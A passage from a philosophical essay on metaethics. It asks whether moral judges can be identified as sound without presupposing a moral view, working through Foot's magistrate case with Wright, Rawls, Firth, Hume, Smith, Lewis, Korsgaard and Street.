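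Wright avoided a similar problem in his account of intention. People are usually right about what they intend unless they are deceiving themselves, but a condition that excludes every kind of self-deception comes close to excluding every way of being wrong. He therefore dropped the condition and presumed that people are not deceiving themselves until there is evidence that they are, as when a man says he intends to give up drinking but keeps buying whisky. We might similarly presume that a judge is morally suitable until we have evidence against her. But the presumption would cover both Ruth and Saul, and evidence against either of them would presumably have to be evidence of bad moral judgement. Miller (2009), in *Primary qualities, secondary qualities and the truth about intention*, also argues that Wright's defence of his view of intention would equally show that judgement fixes shape.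 If Miller is right, the method is too permissive to rescue the comparison between values and colours.

Ideal observer theories instead replace "morally suitable" with a description of the judge's psychology, as does David Lewis's theory that valuable things are those we would be disposed to value if we imagined them fully. *Moral facts and suitably informed subjects* (McGonigal, 2005) examines a detailed attempt by Alison Denham. Denham's judge has no relevant false beliefs and knows what other people's concerns feel like from the inside. The judge sees the moral aspect of a situation directly, as we see a rabbit in the lines of a cartoon, rather than deducing a verdict from a rule.

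This is more substantial than "or whatever", but Denham also thinks nobody ever fully reaches this ideal state. McGonigal objects that in that case we would have no moral concepts at all. On Denham's view, people who can't see moral aspects directly must borrow their moral concepts from people who can, as a colour-blind person learns to talk about red from people who see it. If nobody could see red, the colour-blind person would learn nothing by trying to work out what people who saw it would say. Denham could reply that some people do reach the ideal state, although nobody can tell who they are. McGonigal thinks Denham would then have to give up her claim that in every moral disagreement one party is at fault. The reply would not help Ruth much either, since she wants to know whether she is one of these people.

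A psychological description must also pass the a priori test. Denham's judge could feel the terror of the scapegoat and of all five hostages and still, apparently without contradiction, reach the wrong verdict. Wright has not proved that every such description would fail, but anyone who offers one has to show that an informed, sympathetic judge who fits it could not be mistaken.

### Judging from inside moral thought

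McDowell can accept that fitness to judge is a moral question and deny that this is a problem. In a thesis, Patkowski defends him, arguing that McDowell meant the comparison with colour only to show that objective values are possible, whereas Wright took it as an attempt to show that they are real.

McDowell (1988), in *Projection and Truth in Ethics*, questioned the choice between tracking and fixing. Blackburn had written that realists see the moral features of things as the parents of our sentiments, while followers of Hume see them as the children. McDowell suggested that they might be siblings. His example was comedy. We can't explain being funny as a tendency to make people laugh, since people also laugh from embarrassment. The right response is amusement, but perhaps nobody can say what amusement is except as finding something funny. If so, we can't understand the response first and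 then use it to explain the property. Nausea is different, because we can understand it without having the idea that some things are nauseating. David Wiggins defended a similar view in *A Sensible Subjectivism?* (1987), treating properties and responses as pairs that people refine together.

On this view, we assess someone's sense of humour by whether it responds to what is really funny, and we use our own sense of humour to work out what that is. McDowell thought that we could assess moral sensibilities in a similar way, by using our own, with argument playing a larger part. He held that to earn the right to call moral judgements true, we must be able to distinguish giving people reasons to change their minds from manipulating them, but that these can be moral reasons. For example, Ruth may tell Saul that he is overlooking what it means for a court to condemn a man it knows to be innocent,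 and she need not put this in terms that someone without moral concepts could follow.

Wright had considered a defence of this kind in his 1987 lecture, a few months before McDowell gave his. Wright granted that when two people disagree about a joke, a realist about humour can say that one of them has missed the fact that the joke is funny, since not every factual mistake rests on a mistake about something else. But the realist must then explain how people detect such facts, and saying that they have a sense of humour or a conscience does not explain this.

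The realist may complain that Wright is demanding an explanation from natural science, and that an account of moral knowledge should be free to use moral claims. Wright thought this complaint was fair but did little to help the realist. If Ruth says that she knows the framing is wrong because she knows that it is wrong to punish the innocent, she explains one piece of moral knowledge by another, but not how she could have any. By contrast, we explain Wright's ability to see the telephone on his desk in terms of light, eyes and the telephone, and he can see it whether or not anyone knows the physics.

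This is a good objection to the view that we perceive moral facts by some undiscovered mechanism. I doubt that it refutes McDowell, who also rejected mysterious moral faculties and thought that vague analogies with perception justified nothing. His claim is about which reasons we may use in assessing moral judgements, and those reasons could be good even if nobody has explained how we acquired the ability to recognise them.

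Wright later accepted part of this picture. In 1995 he allowed that moral claims can be true and that moral opinion can improve, but held that we can speak of improvement only "from within a committed moral point of view". He still denied that moral judgement represents independent facts. If two photographs of the same scene conflict, one of the cameras was faulty or somebody misused it. Similarly, a realist must find a fault of reasoning, information or constitution behind every moral dispute that does not come from vagueness, and Wright doubted that disputes about mercy-killing or the status of animals always involve such a fault. Ruth can still accuse Saul of a shortcoming, but it will be a moral one, which nobody can recognise without taking a moral view.

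### How far the argument reaches

Wright was asking what makes moral judgements true. The hospital choosing an ethics committee only wants reliable judges, and it may find some even if morals fail Wright's tests. Shape fails the tests too, yet we can easily find reliable judges of shape by asking people about some tiles and then measuring them. We may assume any facts about shape that we know when choosing these judges. We can also learn from experience, rather than by reflection, that people with good eyesight do better.

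The hospital has no morally neutral test of who judges well, although it can correct factual mistakes. If a candidate thinks a treatment is cruel only because she falsely believes it is painful, a doctor can correct her without taking a view about cruelty. But to find out whether sympathetic people are better moral judges than detached ones, the hospital needs cases to which it already knows the answers, and it can know those only by moral judgement. It could use cases that nobody on the staff disputes, such as a surgeon who hides a botched operation to protect his reputation. Candidates who see nothing wrong with this would be a poor choice. But Ruth and Saul would both condemn the surgeon, and doing well on an easy case is only weak evidence about who does better on a hard one.

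The moral question that a judge's fitness depends on need not be the one in dispute. Suppose two of the guests disagree about whether Jones's joke was culpably insensitive, but agree that it is bad to humiliate people and that anyone who enjoys seeing others humiliated is unfit to judge. They might then discover, from how one of them behaved on other evenings, that he does enjoy it. With this shared-premise specification, they can conclude that he is unfit to judge without assuming anything about the joke.

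This would not satisfy someone who thinks that judgement fixes all moral truth. If fit judges make it true that the joke was wrong, and being fit includes disapproving of humiliation, then something must make it true that humiliation is bad. If other fit judges make that true, we can ask the same about their fitness. We would then go on forever, return to a claim we had already used, or reach a moral truth that no judgement fixed. Two people in an argument can stop much sooner, at a moral claim they both accept, so Wright's independence condition is stricter than anything Ruth needs to argue fairly with Saul.

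Whether they can stop before reaching the question in dispute depends on the case. The premise that the man's death matters as much as a hostage's excludes neither Ruth nor Saul. To exclude Saul, Ruth needs a condition about how a judge should weigh killing one person against failing to save five, which is almost the question they started with. She may do better with a case less like this one. If Saul agrees that a doctor must not kill one patient to make a serum that would save five others, and would distrust anyone who thought otherwise, she can ask him what makes the magistrate different. He may have an answer, or he may decide that the doctor should kill the patient too, and then she will have to look for another claim he accepts.

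## Describing the good judge by knowledge, impartiality and sympathy

Ruth's search for a claim that Saul accepts may take a long time, and she will have to start again with her next opponent. A description of good judges that everyone could accept in advance would save her these searches. Philosophers who have tried to give one usually begin with traits that people want in any judge, such as knowledge, fairness and sympathy, and try to explain them without mentioning any verdicts.

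### Hume's true judges

Hume's *Of the Standard of Taste* is a famous attempt of this kind for judgements of art. Hume accepted that beauty depends on what people feel, but thought it as absurd to rank the poet John Ogilby with Milton as to think a molehill as high as a mountain. A critic's taste can be impaired, just as a fever can impair the palate. Hume therefore took the standard of taste to be the joint verdict of true judges, who have good sense, delicate taste, practice in the art, wide experience of comparing works, and no prejudice.

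Hume explained delicacy with a story from *Don Quixote*. Two men taste a barrel of wine and call it good, but one notices a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. People laugh at them until someone empties the barrel and finds a key on a leather thong at the bottom. Like the printer's record of the numerals on the optician's plates, the key gave the bystanders evidence that did not depend on anyone's palate. Hume admitted that without the key, the men's taste would have been just as delicate but harder to prove.

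A poem contains nothing like the key in the barrel that proved Hume's wine tasters right. Hume suggested that we instead show a bad critic a principle of art, confirm it with examples that work on the critic's own taste, and then show that it applies to the disputed poem. Ruth tried something similar when she asked Saul about the doctor and the serum. But this method can correct Saul only if he already reacts to the examples as she does.

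Some readers have accused Hume of arguing in a circle by defining good art as whatever true judges admire, and true judges as the people who admire good art. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Aesthetics* explains, his list of a true judge's traits avoids this. We can find out how widely a critic has read without knowing which poems are good. But commentators who follow Peter Kivy think the list only postpones the problem, because we must still decide whether the critic's responses are delicate enough and whether he has made the right comparisons.

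Hume held that these are questions of fact. People may argue about whether someone is free from prejudice, but they argue about many other facts too. His claim is hardest to believe when the alleged prejudice is moral. He wanted critics to make allowances for foreign customs, and not to sneer at ancient poems in which princesses fetch their own water. But he counted it a real flaw in a poem to describe vice without condemning it, even where he could excuse the poet because of the age he lived in. He also thought that a man confident in his own moral standard was right not to bend it for any writer. Hume's unprejudiced critic therefore judges by the morals he already holds. That may be acceptable when we want an opinion of Homer, but Ruth and Saul need to examine the judge's morals.

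### Rawls's competent judges

Rawls (1951), in *Outline of a Decision Procedure for Ethics*, proposed to look for moral principles roughly as logicians look for rules of evidence. Logicians study how people weigh evidence in daily life and in science, and try to state the rules they seem to follow. Rawls wanted to collect the judgements that competent people make when interests conflict, and find principles that would yield the same judgements if someone applied them deliberately. He first had to say who counts as competent.

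A competent judge has at least normal intelligence, of the kind that intelligence tests measure. She has the general knowledge of an average intelligent person and knows the particular facts of the case. She is reasonable, which means she follows evidence, looks for reasons on both sides, is willing to change her mind, and tries to correct for her own prejudices. She also has sympathetic knowledge of the interests at stake, either because she has had them herself or because she can imagine what they mean to the people who have them.

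Rawls insisted that we must not define a judge's competence by her verdicts in particular cases or by the principles she accepts. He wanted to support a principle by showing that competent judges seem to apply it intuitively, which would be no support if applying it were part of what made them competent. He instead chose traits that help people find things out in any subject, and added the habits of imagination that seem necessary for fair decisions. He wrote that ideologies reserve the knowledge of justice for some race or class, although belonging to that group has no known connection with coming to know anything.

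The ban excludes the definitions Ruth and Saul once offered each other, in which a sound judge either treats innocence as an absolute bar to punishment or counts only deaths. But a description can satisfy the ban and still favour one side, so we need to look at the traits.

Intelligence is as neutral as any of the criteria, because an examiner can measure it without holding a moral opinion. Ruth and Saul both have enough of it. Rawls required only ordinary intelligence because he assumed that people who have it also have moral insight. Someone who believes that only very clever people can see moral truths would object, but neither Ruth nor Saul believes that.

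General knowledge is neutral too. Knowledge of the facts of the case is less neutral, since nobody can learn everything about a town, and someone must decide what to look up. Ruth would want to know how the court would go about condemning the man, and Saul might think this made no difference. They can avoid a quarrel by learning every fact that either considers relevant.

Most of what Rawls wrote about reasonableness would apply equally to a detective. The requirement of an open mind is more awkward, because Anscombe thought an open mind about some questions was a sign of corruption. Nobody can refuse to consider executing an innocent man and also be ready to reconsider that refusal whenever someone offers a new argument. The description therefore seems to exclude Anscombe, at least on this subject, before she gives a verdict. It doesn't exclude Ruth, who has been discussing the matter with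 Saul. The requirement to correct for one's prejudices raises a different difficulty, because Rawls included moral leanings among the things to correct for. Ruth can correct for her squeamishness only if she can tell it apart from her sense of justice, and Saul thinks she can't.

### Treating every interest as one's own

Besides sympathetic knowledge, which seems to be another kind of information, Rawls required the judge to appraise each interest with the care she would give it if it were her own. She must also ask what she would think just if all the interests were as fully hers as they are other people's. How much morality these requirements assume depends on how one reads them.

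Impartiality may mean only that the judge must give every interest equal attention. She must imagine the scapegoat's terror as carefully as the hostages', but she is then free to decide how much each should count. This requirement is close to neutral between moral views. A judge could fully understand how badly the rioters want someone to hang and still give that wish no weight.

If she must also give equal weight to equally strong interests, she accepts a moral principle, usually called equal consideration. Ruth and Saul both accept it for these six lives, but the mob's ringleader, who values the scapegoat's people less, rejects it. Someone who thinks the interests of wicked people count for less might also reject it, and would want to know how the hostages had lived. It is probably right to call the ringleader prejudiced, but this is a moral criticism, and he might pass any test of intelligence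 or general knowledge.

A judge who literally treats all six lives as her own will presumably frame the man, just as a person who values six things equally, and can keep either five of them or one, will keep the five. Campbell (2018), in *The Benevolent Ideal Observer Theory*, explains that the economist John Harsanyi used a related thought to argue for utilitarianism. Harsanyi's observer has an equal chance of turning out to be any of the people affected. Here, her chance of survival is 5/6 if the magistrate frames the man and 1/6 if he refuses, so she would choose the framing out of self-interest alone. Ruth can agree that she would take this gamble but deny that it shows what a court may do to a man who never agreed to it.

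Rawls wanted the judge to imagine all the interests as her own and then decide as her sense of justice requires, rather than add up lives in this way. That leaves room for Ruth's verdict. But then the judge's sense of justice settles the magistrate's case, and Rawls did not explain how to recognise a good sense of justice. In 1971, while arguing against utilitarianism, he described its classical form as closely related to the idea of an impartial sympathetic spectator.

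### Considered judgements and contested cases

Even competent people judge badly when they are frightened or badly informed, so Rawls used only their considered judgements. He laid down seven conditions:

1. The judge will not suffer for deciding one way rather than another.
2. She does not stand to gain from her decision.
3. The case is a real conflict of interests, and preferably an ordinary one that is not especially difficult.
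4. She has looked carefully into the facts, and everyone concerned has had a fair chance to put their side.
5. She feels certain of her judgement.
6. The judgement is stable, meaning that competent judges at other times and places have decided similar cases in the same way.
7. She does not reach it by consciously and systematically applying ethical principles.

Most of these conditions guard against familiar sources of error, and people who disagree about a case can often agree on whether the judge met them. But Foot invented the magistrate case, and Rawls excluded judgements about invented cases, so Ruth's and Saul's verdicts don't count.

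The ban on consciously applied principles has a good purpose, since we can't fairly test a principle against judgements that people reached by using it. But Rawls let judges rely on common-sense rules, such as that people ought to keep their promises. If "don't punish the innocent" is a common-sense rule and "do whatever saves the most lives" is an ethical principle, then Ruth's judgement of a real case might qualify where Saul's did not, although she relied on a rule as much as he did.

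Rawls's stability requirement has the largest effect. He imagined a type of case that a third of competent judges decide one way and a third the opposite way, while the rest say they don't know. He counted none of these as considered judgements, because he thought it unreasonable to be confident of a judgement that competent people dispute. So if a real magistrate faced the same choice, and competent judges split as Ruth and Saul do, Rawls would discard both verdicts.

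Alican (2017), in *Rawls's Justification Model for Ethics*, objects that this makes agreement true by definition. Nobody could discover that competent judges differ in their considered judgements, because a judgement on which they differ does not count as considered. Alican suggests calling a judgement "sensible" if it meets the other six conditions, and sensible judgements may not agree. He concludes that the procedure can justify only, or mostly, what people already accept.

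Rawls also thought that principles drawn from the agreed cases could settle disputed ones, including questions about punishment. Competent judges should come to accept a good principle through free discussion, and nearly all of them should find the way it resolves hard cases acceptable. Sometimes they should even drop a considered judgement because of it. For example, people often blame someone for a trait that the person's choices could not have changed, and withdraw the blame when someone points this out. Rawls later developed this mutual correction of principles and judgements into the method of reflective equilibrium.

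Rawls used the Inquisition to show how one might argue from agreed principles. The inquisitors claimed that heretics endangered other people's salvation. Rawls answered with the principle that nobody may deny one person's claim for the sake of another's without good evidence that the two will conflict, and the inquisitors had no such evidence. Someone who accepts this principle in other disputes can follow the argument without first favouring religious freedom.

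But Ruth and Saul do not disagree about evidence, and Rawls's principles give them less help. One of the seven requires judges to satisfy as many competing claims as possible, so far as the other principles allow. This favours Saul, because five people have a claim to life on one side and only one on the other, and none of the other principles mentions innocence or treats killing someone as worse than failing to save him. Another principle recommends an impartial method, such as drawing cards, when judges cannot satisfy all of several equal claims, so the scapegoat might at least be entitled to a lottery. Ruth would accept neither result. If many competent judges are like her, the principles fail the test of settling hard cases acceptably, and Rawls did not allow us to use her verdict as a reason to call her incompetent.

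### Firth's ideal observer

Whereas Rawls described people one might meet, Roderick Firth's *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952) explains what moral claims mean by describing an observer nobody is likely to meet. Roughly, to call an act wrong is to say that any ideal observer would disapprove of it. The encyclopedia entry *Ideal Observer Theories of Ethics* notes that most such theories treat the observer as hypothetical, so acts can be wrong even if no such being exists. Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) adds that an act is wrong because the observer would disapprove of it, and that he does not detect a wrongness that was already there. This puts the theory on Euthyphro's side of Wright's contrast.

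Firth's observer knows every non-ethical fact. He must know all of them, not just the relevant ones, because which facts are relevant is partly an ethical question. He is also "omnipercipient", able to imagine vividly everything he knows. In a passage that Campbell quotes, Firth suggests that we treat strangers worse than brothers largely because we imagine their joys and sorrows less vividly. The observer is disinterested, with no personal stake and no favourites. He is dispassionate, so emotions such as jealousy and personal hatred do not sway him. His reactions are consistent, and he is otherwise a normal human being.

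Richard Brandt admired much of this theory. Kawall quotes his 1955 list of its merits, which include explaining why we want advice from knowledgeable and impartial people, why we reject our own past opinions when they seem to reflect self-interest, and how two people can agree about the nature of an act but disagree about whether it is right.

Brandt also wanted to change the theory. According to Campbell, he proposed an account of being "relevantly informed" that would avoid both circularity and omniscience. One way is to count a fact as relevant if learning it would change the observer's reaction, whether or not it should. Brandt disagreed more seriously with Firth's claim that a moral statement means the same thing whoever makes it. He defended a relativist version of the theory, on which Ruth and Saul could be talking about the reactions of different sorts of observer.

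Firth, who replied to Brandt in 1955, had designed his theory to avoid relativism because he thought ordinary moral language is absolutist. When Ruth calls the framing wrong and Saul says it isn't, they seem to contradict each other, but on a relativist theory they may not be. *Absolutist-Dispositional Meta-Ethics and Genuine Moral Disagreement* (2022) defends Firth on this point. On his theory, Ruth and Saul make conflicting claims about the same observers, so their disagreement is genuine, though this does not show that either of them is right.

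Suppose we give Ruth and Saul all of Firth's traits. Each knows how the trial will go, how long each of the six people would otherwise have lived, and what the town will come to believe about its courts. Each can vividly imagine the fear of all six, and neither has a friend in the town or bears anyone a grudge. They are also consistent, so Ruth condemns the doctor who kills a patient to make a serum, and Saul has decided to approve of him.

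Ruth and Saul could still disagree. "Never kill an innocent person to save others" and "save as many people as you can" are both general and favour nobody in particular, so a disinterested observer could hold either. Imagining the case more vividly might even strengthen their opposing views, because Ruth would now feel what it is like to be condemned by a court that knows you are innocent, and Saul would feel the five deaths he had previously only counted.

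Firth could reply that we don't know this, since nobody has ever been omniscient and complete knowledge might lead Ruth and Saul to agree. But Ruth needs to show that they would agree on her view. If they still disagreed, then on Firth's definition it would be false that the framing is wrong, because one ideal observer does not disapprove of it, and also false that it is right, because the other does not approve. On Brandt's version, the framing could be wrong as Ruth uses the word and right as Saul uses it.

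To apply the theory, people must also be able to tell how an ideal observer would react. Some critics think we can't. Kawall replies that we can predict a bat's reactions without echolocating ourselves, and that our predictions need only be reliable, not certain. For example, if an act involves torture, we can expect an ideal observer to react badly, just as we do. This is a fair answer to the critics, but it will lead Ruth to predict that the observer shares her horror and Saul to predict that the observer doesn't.

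Kawall accepts that people can disagree about who has reached an ideal standpoint, and recommends that they share information and look for one another's biases. Ruth and Saul have done both. Kawall also thinks that reliable prediction requires a virtuous character as well as knowledge. We would therefore need to know who is virtuous to find out whose predictions to trust.

### Making the observer benevolent

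Firth considered adding love and compassion to the description of a good judge and decided against it. He thought they might make someone a better person without making him a better judge, and that they seem useful in a judge only because they are closely related to knowledge and disinterestedness. Jonathan Harrison, who raised fourteen concerns about the theory in 1956, found a spectator with passions more plausible. By 1971, however, he thought nobody could add substantive character traits to the description without circularity.

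Many philosophers have nonetheless imagined the observer as benevolent. Mill wrote that a utilitarian must be as impartial between himself and others as "a disinterested and benevolent spectator". R. M. Hare attributed a benevolent observer to Firth, which Campbell points out is a mistake. Campbell himself defends a benevolent observer, who knows the relevant facts, reasons well, and cares impartially about the welfare of conscious creatures for its own sake. The observer has only the psychology that this requires. On his view, things have moral value because of how this observer would respond to them.

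This makes the magistrate's case much easier. An observer who cares only about welfare, and about everyone's equally, has no separate objection to killing an innocent man, so he will prefer one death to five unless the damage to the courts outweighs the difference. Campbell arrives at a form of utilitarianism and accepts some of its least popular consequences, including Derek Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion that a large enough population of people whose lives are barely worth living would be better than a smaller one whose lives are excellent. Campbell would also replace talk of duty and wrongness with comparisons of value, so he would presumably call framing the innocent man better, but not right.

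Ruth can complain that Campbell has given the observer Saul's priorities. But Campbell is recommending a revised concept of moral value, not claiming to describe what people already mean by it, and he argues that his concept serves the aims of moral theory better than its rivals do. This is an honest way to take sides, and Ruth should consider his arguments. She has no reason, however, to treat the observer's verdict as further evidence against her, since she can see that it comes from the priorities Campbell gave the observer.

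Sympathy doesn't have to lead to this kind of benevolence either. In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith described a spectator who imagines himself in a person's place and approves of that person's feelings if he comes to share them. Such a spectator might fully share the scapegoat's resentment of a magistrate who has him killed. He might share less of the hostages' resentment of a magistrate who refuses, because it is the mob that kills them. He could therefore attend equally closely to all six people and still side with Ruth. Choosing between Smith's spectator and Campbell's already involves taking a view about what matters in the case.

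### Sparse and rich descriptions

Describing the good judge by traits like these leads to a dilemma. A sparse description such as Firth's seems to fit both an idealised Ruth and an idealised Saul, so it cannot show that either is unsound. A richer description can exclude one of them only if it includes a trait on which they differ. In the magistrate's case they seem to differ only in how they weigh killing one person against losing five, and a description that specifies how to weigh these assumes a moral view.

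This does not prove that no description could work. A sparse description still excludes people who are bribed, ignorant or careless, and many real disputes involve at least one such person. People who share the premises of a richer description can use it without objection. There could also be a neutral trait that nobody has thought of and that only one of the two has, though we would need some reason to think that it makes people better moral judges.

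*Virtues, Ideal Observers, and the Foundations of Normativity* (2001), Kawall's dissertation, tries to give a richer description of the ideal observer without simply choosing one. The ideal observer has whatever traits some less ideal observers would count as ideal, and those observers have the traits that psychologically healthy people count as ideal. The description would then rest on the opinions of healthy people, whom a doctor might be able to identify without a moral theory. But healthy people may disagree. If Ruth wants an observer who refuses to sacrifice the innocent, and Saul wants one who cares only about how many people live, they could well end up with different ideal observers. If Saul calls Ruth unhealthy, he will need evidence other than the traits she picked. Kawall also considers defining the observer as virtuous, and grants that this would need an independent account of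 the virtues.

Hume allowed that some differences between critics are blameless. A reader may prefer Ovid at twenty, Horace at forty and Tacitus at fifty, and there is no standard by which to call any of these preferences wrong. Perhaps Ruth and Saul also differ blamelessly, and neither has a better claim to be sound. But Hume did not extend this tolerance to what he considered vice, and it is harder to accept when someone has to act. The magistrate must either hang the man or let him go, so he needs to know which of his advisers to believe.

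## Whether full rationality would bring moral judges to agree

The magistrate could ask which of his advisers is more rational. Ruth reveres innocence and Saul counts lives. Neither claims to share the other's standard, but both claim to be rational and would be embarrassed to be proved otherwise. If all fully rational people would reach the same verdict about the framing, the magistrate could choose an adviser by testing how they reason, without anyone having to agree on a moral standard first.

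Michael Smith recounts Foot's reason for caution in his part of *Dispositional Theories of Value* (1989), a symposium by Smith, Lewis and Johnston. Etiquette requires a third-person reply to a letter written in the third person. The rule applies to you even if you don't care about etiquette, but nobody thinks you irrational for writing back "I would love to come". Moral requirements also apply to people who don't care about them, but this alone cannot show that immoral people are irrational. Anyone who thinks they are must explain, without begging the question, how morality differs from etiquette.

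### Coherence and responding to reasons

In one sense, people are rational if their attitudes fit together. Such people don't contradict themselves, they take effective means to their ends, and they don't prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Suppose Saul wanted above all to save the hostages, knew that only the framing would save them, and still opposed it. An examiner could find him incoherent without an opinion about the framing. But the examiner would also have to judge a person rational who coherently wanted something terrible.

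In another sense, people are rational if they respond correctly to the reasons they have. Derek Parfit used the word in roughly this way in *On What Matters* (2011). A man who knows that his hand is on a hot stove and has no wish to move it is failing to respond to a reason, though he may not be contradicting himself. Whether Saul is rational in this sense depends on what reasons there are. Saul knows that the scapegoat is innocent, so he is responding badly if that innocence is a decisive reason to spare the man, while Ruth is responding badly if the five deaths outweigh it. The examiner would therefore have to settle their dispute before she could mark either of them for rationality.

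An argument can easily start with the first sense of "fully rational" and slip into the second. Jaffro (2015), in *Are moral reasons response-dependent?*, imagines wanting to tell a neighbour how ugly his garden dwarfs are. A fully rational adviser would presumably want you to keep quiet, perhaps because the neighbour has a right to decorate his own garden, is sensitive, or will go on living next to you. Each explanation draws on some view about how to treat people. If "fully rational" means having a sense of duty or maximising happiness, then saying that rational people would keep quiet amounts to saying that moral people would.

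### Smith's fully rational agents

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith tried to reach moral conclusions from something close to the first sense. As Sobel (1999) explains in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?*, Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones, and deliberates correctly. She imagines her options vividly and makes no mistakes about means and ends. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she tries to make her desires coherent and justified as a whole. None of these conditions specifies what she must want. Smith then held that people have reason to do something in given circumstances only if all fully rational agents would want it done in those circumstances.

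By "all" he meant every possible rational agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why by imagining a world where everyone wants only that there be as much pleasure as possible. The people there agree only by accident, since they could all have wanted something else. Smith thought an objective morality could not rest on such an accident.

This demand for agreement sounds absurd when applied to drinks. Smith prefers beer to wine, and reasoning won't make everyone share that preference. He replied that a person's tastes are part of her circumstances, so rational agents can agree that anyone who prefers wine has a reason to visit a good wine bar. Sobel thinks this answer is clever but points out that it doesn't extend to moral convictions. He borrows a contrast between tastes and ideals from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but would gladly eat it if he came to like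 it, whereas he wants not to be cruel even if he came to enjoy cruelty. Rational agents would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are tastes and which are ideals, and then share the same ideals. Ruth's objection to framing the man is an ideal in this sense, because she would not want herself to frame him even if she came to share Saul's priorities.

Smith expected such agreement mainly because of the history of moral argument. He wrote that moral argument tends to bring people into agreement, and that the best explanation is that they are converging on "extremely unobvious a priori moral truths". Some disputes that once looked as hopeless as today's have ended, partly because of argument. *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* calls this the Historical Thesis.

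Sobel replies that much past agreement had other causes. The arguments often contained factual and logical errors, people who might have objected could not, and the parties usually shared an upbringing and a moral vocabulary. Legal slavery, for example, ended partly through argument and partly through naval force. Smith would need cases in which people from radically different cultures came to agree because the reasoning was good. He also weakens his case by endorsing Parfit's 1984 remark that religious belief had prevented the free development of moral reasoning. If so, most of the agreement in the historical record was among people who were reasoning badly.

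A blog post, *convergence ethics and a priori* (2005), defends Smith by arguing that the sceptic's doubt would also apply to truths we can know by reflection alone. Two people might start with very different beliefs about these truths, make their beliefs as coherent as possible, and still disagree, yet we don't usually conclude that there are no such truths. This is a fair warning against demanding agreement everywhere. But most people don't think that a theorem is true because ideal mathematicians would agree on it, so one mathematician's stubborn disagreement wouldn't make it false. Smith's theory does make moral truth depend on agreement, so if even one fully rational agent kept disagreeing, there would be no moral truth.

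Smith now thinks his argument failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on those of the utilitarian Peter Singer and the contractualist T. M. Scanlon. Each weighs the other's premises carefully and finds grounds for rejecting them. Shinger ends up a utilitarian, and Shcanlon ends up believing in duties that utilitarians reject. To say which of them is the ideal reasoner, we would have to say whose premises deserved belief. Smith couldn't give the obvious answer, that good premises are the ones that lead to knowledge of what is desirable, because he was using ideal reasoners to establish what is desirable.

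In 1994 he tried to exclude some reasoners for group-think or intellectual arrogance, but he now admits he never showed how to recognise either fault without presupposing which conclusions ideal reasoners would reach. Ruth and Saul face the same difficulty, since each has listened to the other for a long time without giving way, and each is tempted to call the other arrogant for it.

### Lewis and the meaning of "we"

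David Lewis wanted less agreement than Smith did. In *Dispositional theories of value*, his part of the 1989 symposium, he defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions. He took valuing something to mean wanting to want it, so a smoker who craves a cigarette but wishes he didn't does not value smoking. Conditions are ideal when we have the fullest possible imaginative acquaintance with the thing in question. To find out whether a quiet life is a value, you would imagine living one as thoroughly as you could and notice whether you then wanted to want it.

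The definition leaves open who "we" are, and Lewis admitted that we may not all be alike. He suggested that someone who calls a thing a value makes several claims at once and waits to see which survive. The speaker may hope that all mankind would value it. If that proves false, he can fall back on the claim that most people today would, then that he and his listener would, and finally that he alone would. Egan (2012), in *Relativist Dispositional Theories of Value*, calls the general difficulty a problem about nonconvergence, since something might draw the response from some of us and not from others.

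Ruth and Saul would both want to want all six people to live, so "we" can include them both when they call those lives valuable. When Ruth says that refusing to frame the man is more valuable than saving the five, she may have to narrow "we" to people disposed as she is. On Lewis's theory, she can still make that narrower claim, but it gives her no grounds for criticizing Saul, who imagined the case as fully as she did.

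### Korsgaard's argument from agency

Christine Korsgaard thought we could find moral commitments in what it takes to act at all. *The Sources of Normativity* (1996) starts from the fact that people can step back from their desires. A nurse who wants to go home at the end of a long shift can ask herself whether wanting to is a reason to leave. To answer, she needs a conception of herself that she values, perhaps as a nurse or as a mother, which Korsgaard called a practical identity. She could give up nursing, or even leave her family, but she could not give up every such identity and still have reasons to do anything.

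She therefore needs some identity, simply because she is a reflective being. Korsgaard concluded that anyone who treats any of her identities as giving her reasons must value her own humanity, meaning this reflective nature. Finally, Korsgaard argued that reasons are public, as the meanings of words are. If my pain gives me a reason, you can share that reason, and I can't consistently value humanity in myself and disregard it in you.

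Walden describes the dispute that followed as one between two possible grounds for calling a person's conduct correct. The first is "practical reason as such", which is the same in everyone who can act for reasons, and the second is whatever the person happens to care about. Korsgaard needs the first to yield morality on its own.

The early steps have some force, since it is hard to see how anyone could deliberate while thinking that nothing about herself or her life mattered. The last step is much less secure, because people can understand a reason without sharing it. A chess player, for example, understands her opponent's reason to take her queen but has no reason to help.

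### The coherent Caligula

Gibbard used an imaginary version of the emperor Caligula to illustrate the difficulty, and Sharon Street later used the example to defend her own view. This Caligula wants above all to make other people suffer, whereas the real one probably had many conflicting desires. He knows every relevant fact, chooses his methods well and never contradicts himself. He also imagines his victims' pain in full detail, and this is part of why he wants to cause it.

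Street (2012) defends what she calls Humean constructivism in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco, 2018) describes constructivists as holding that our practical commitments as agents make normative claims true. Street adds that nothing substantive follows from merely having commitments. What a person has reason to do depends on what follows from her own values together with the facts. Street accepts that if Caligula's values really are as Gibbard described, he has most reason to torture people, but she thinks our own values give us excellent reasons to lock him up.

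If rationality is coherence, Caligula, Ruth and Saul are all rational, so the test doesn't distinguish between them. If rationality is responding correctly to reasons, Caligula is irrational, provided that other people's pain gives him a reason to stop. Ruth and Saul both believe that it does, so they can use this as a shared premise when they decide whose moral advice to ignore. But using it against Caligula assumes a moral view he doesn't share. We can be sure that he is mistaken, as is the man who sees nothing wrong with torturing a child, but calling him irrational in this sense adds no evidence that he is. And once reasons count, Ruth and Saul will still disagree, because she will say that innocence gives a decisive reason and he will say that the number of people affected does.

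If Caligula is even possible, fully rational agents do not all converge, which is a serious problem for the theory Smith held in 1994. Sobel notes that, as Smith stated the view, nobody would then have a reason for anything, even for avoiding pain. Smith could retreat to the claim that people have a reason for each particular thing that all rational agents would want. But Caligula does not want torture to stop, so on this version nobody has a reason to stop it. Gilbert Harman had raised a milder case, of a successful criminal who is content with his life and sees no reason to change it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that Smith's response to Harman was inadequate, because any sensible knave would defeat a requirement of unanimity.

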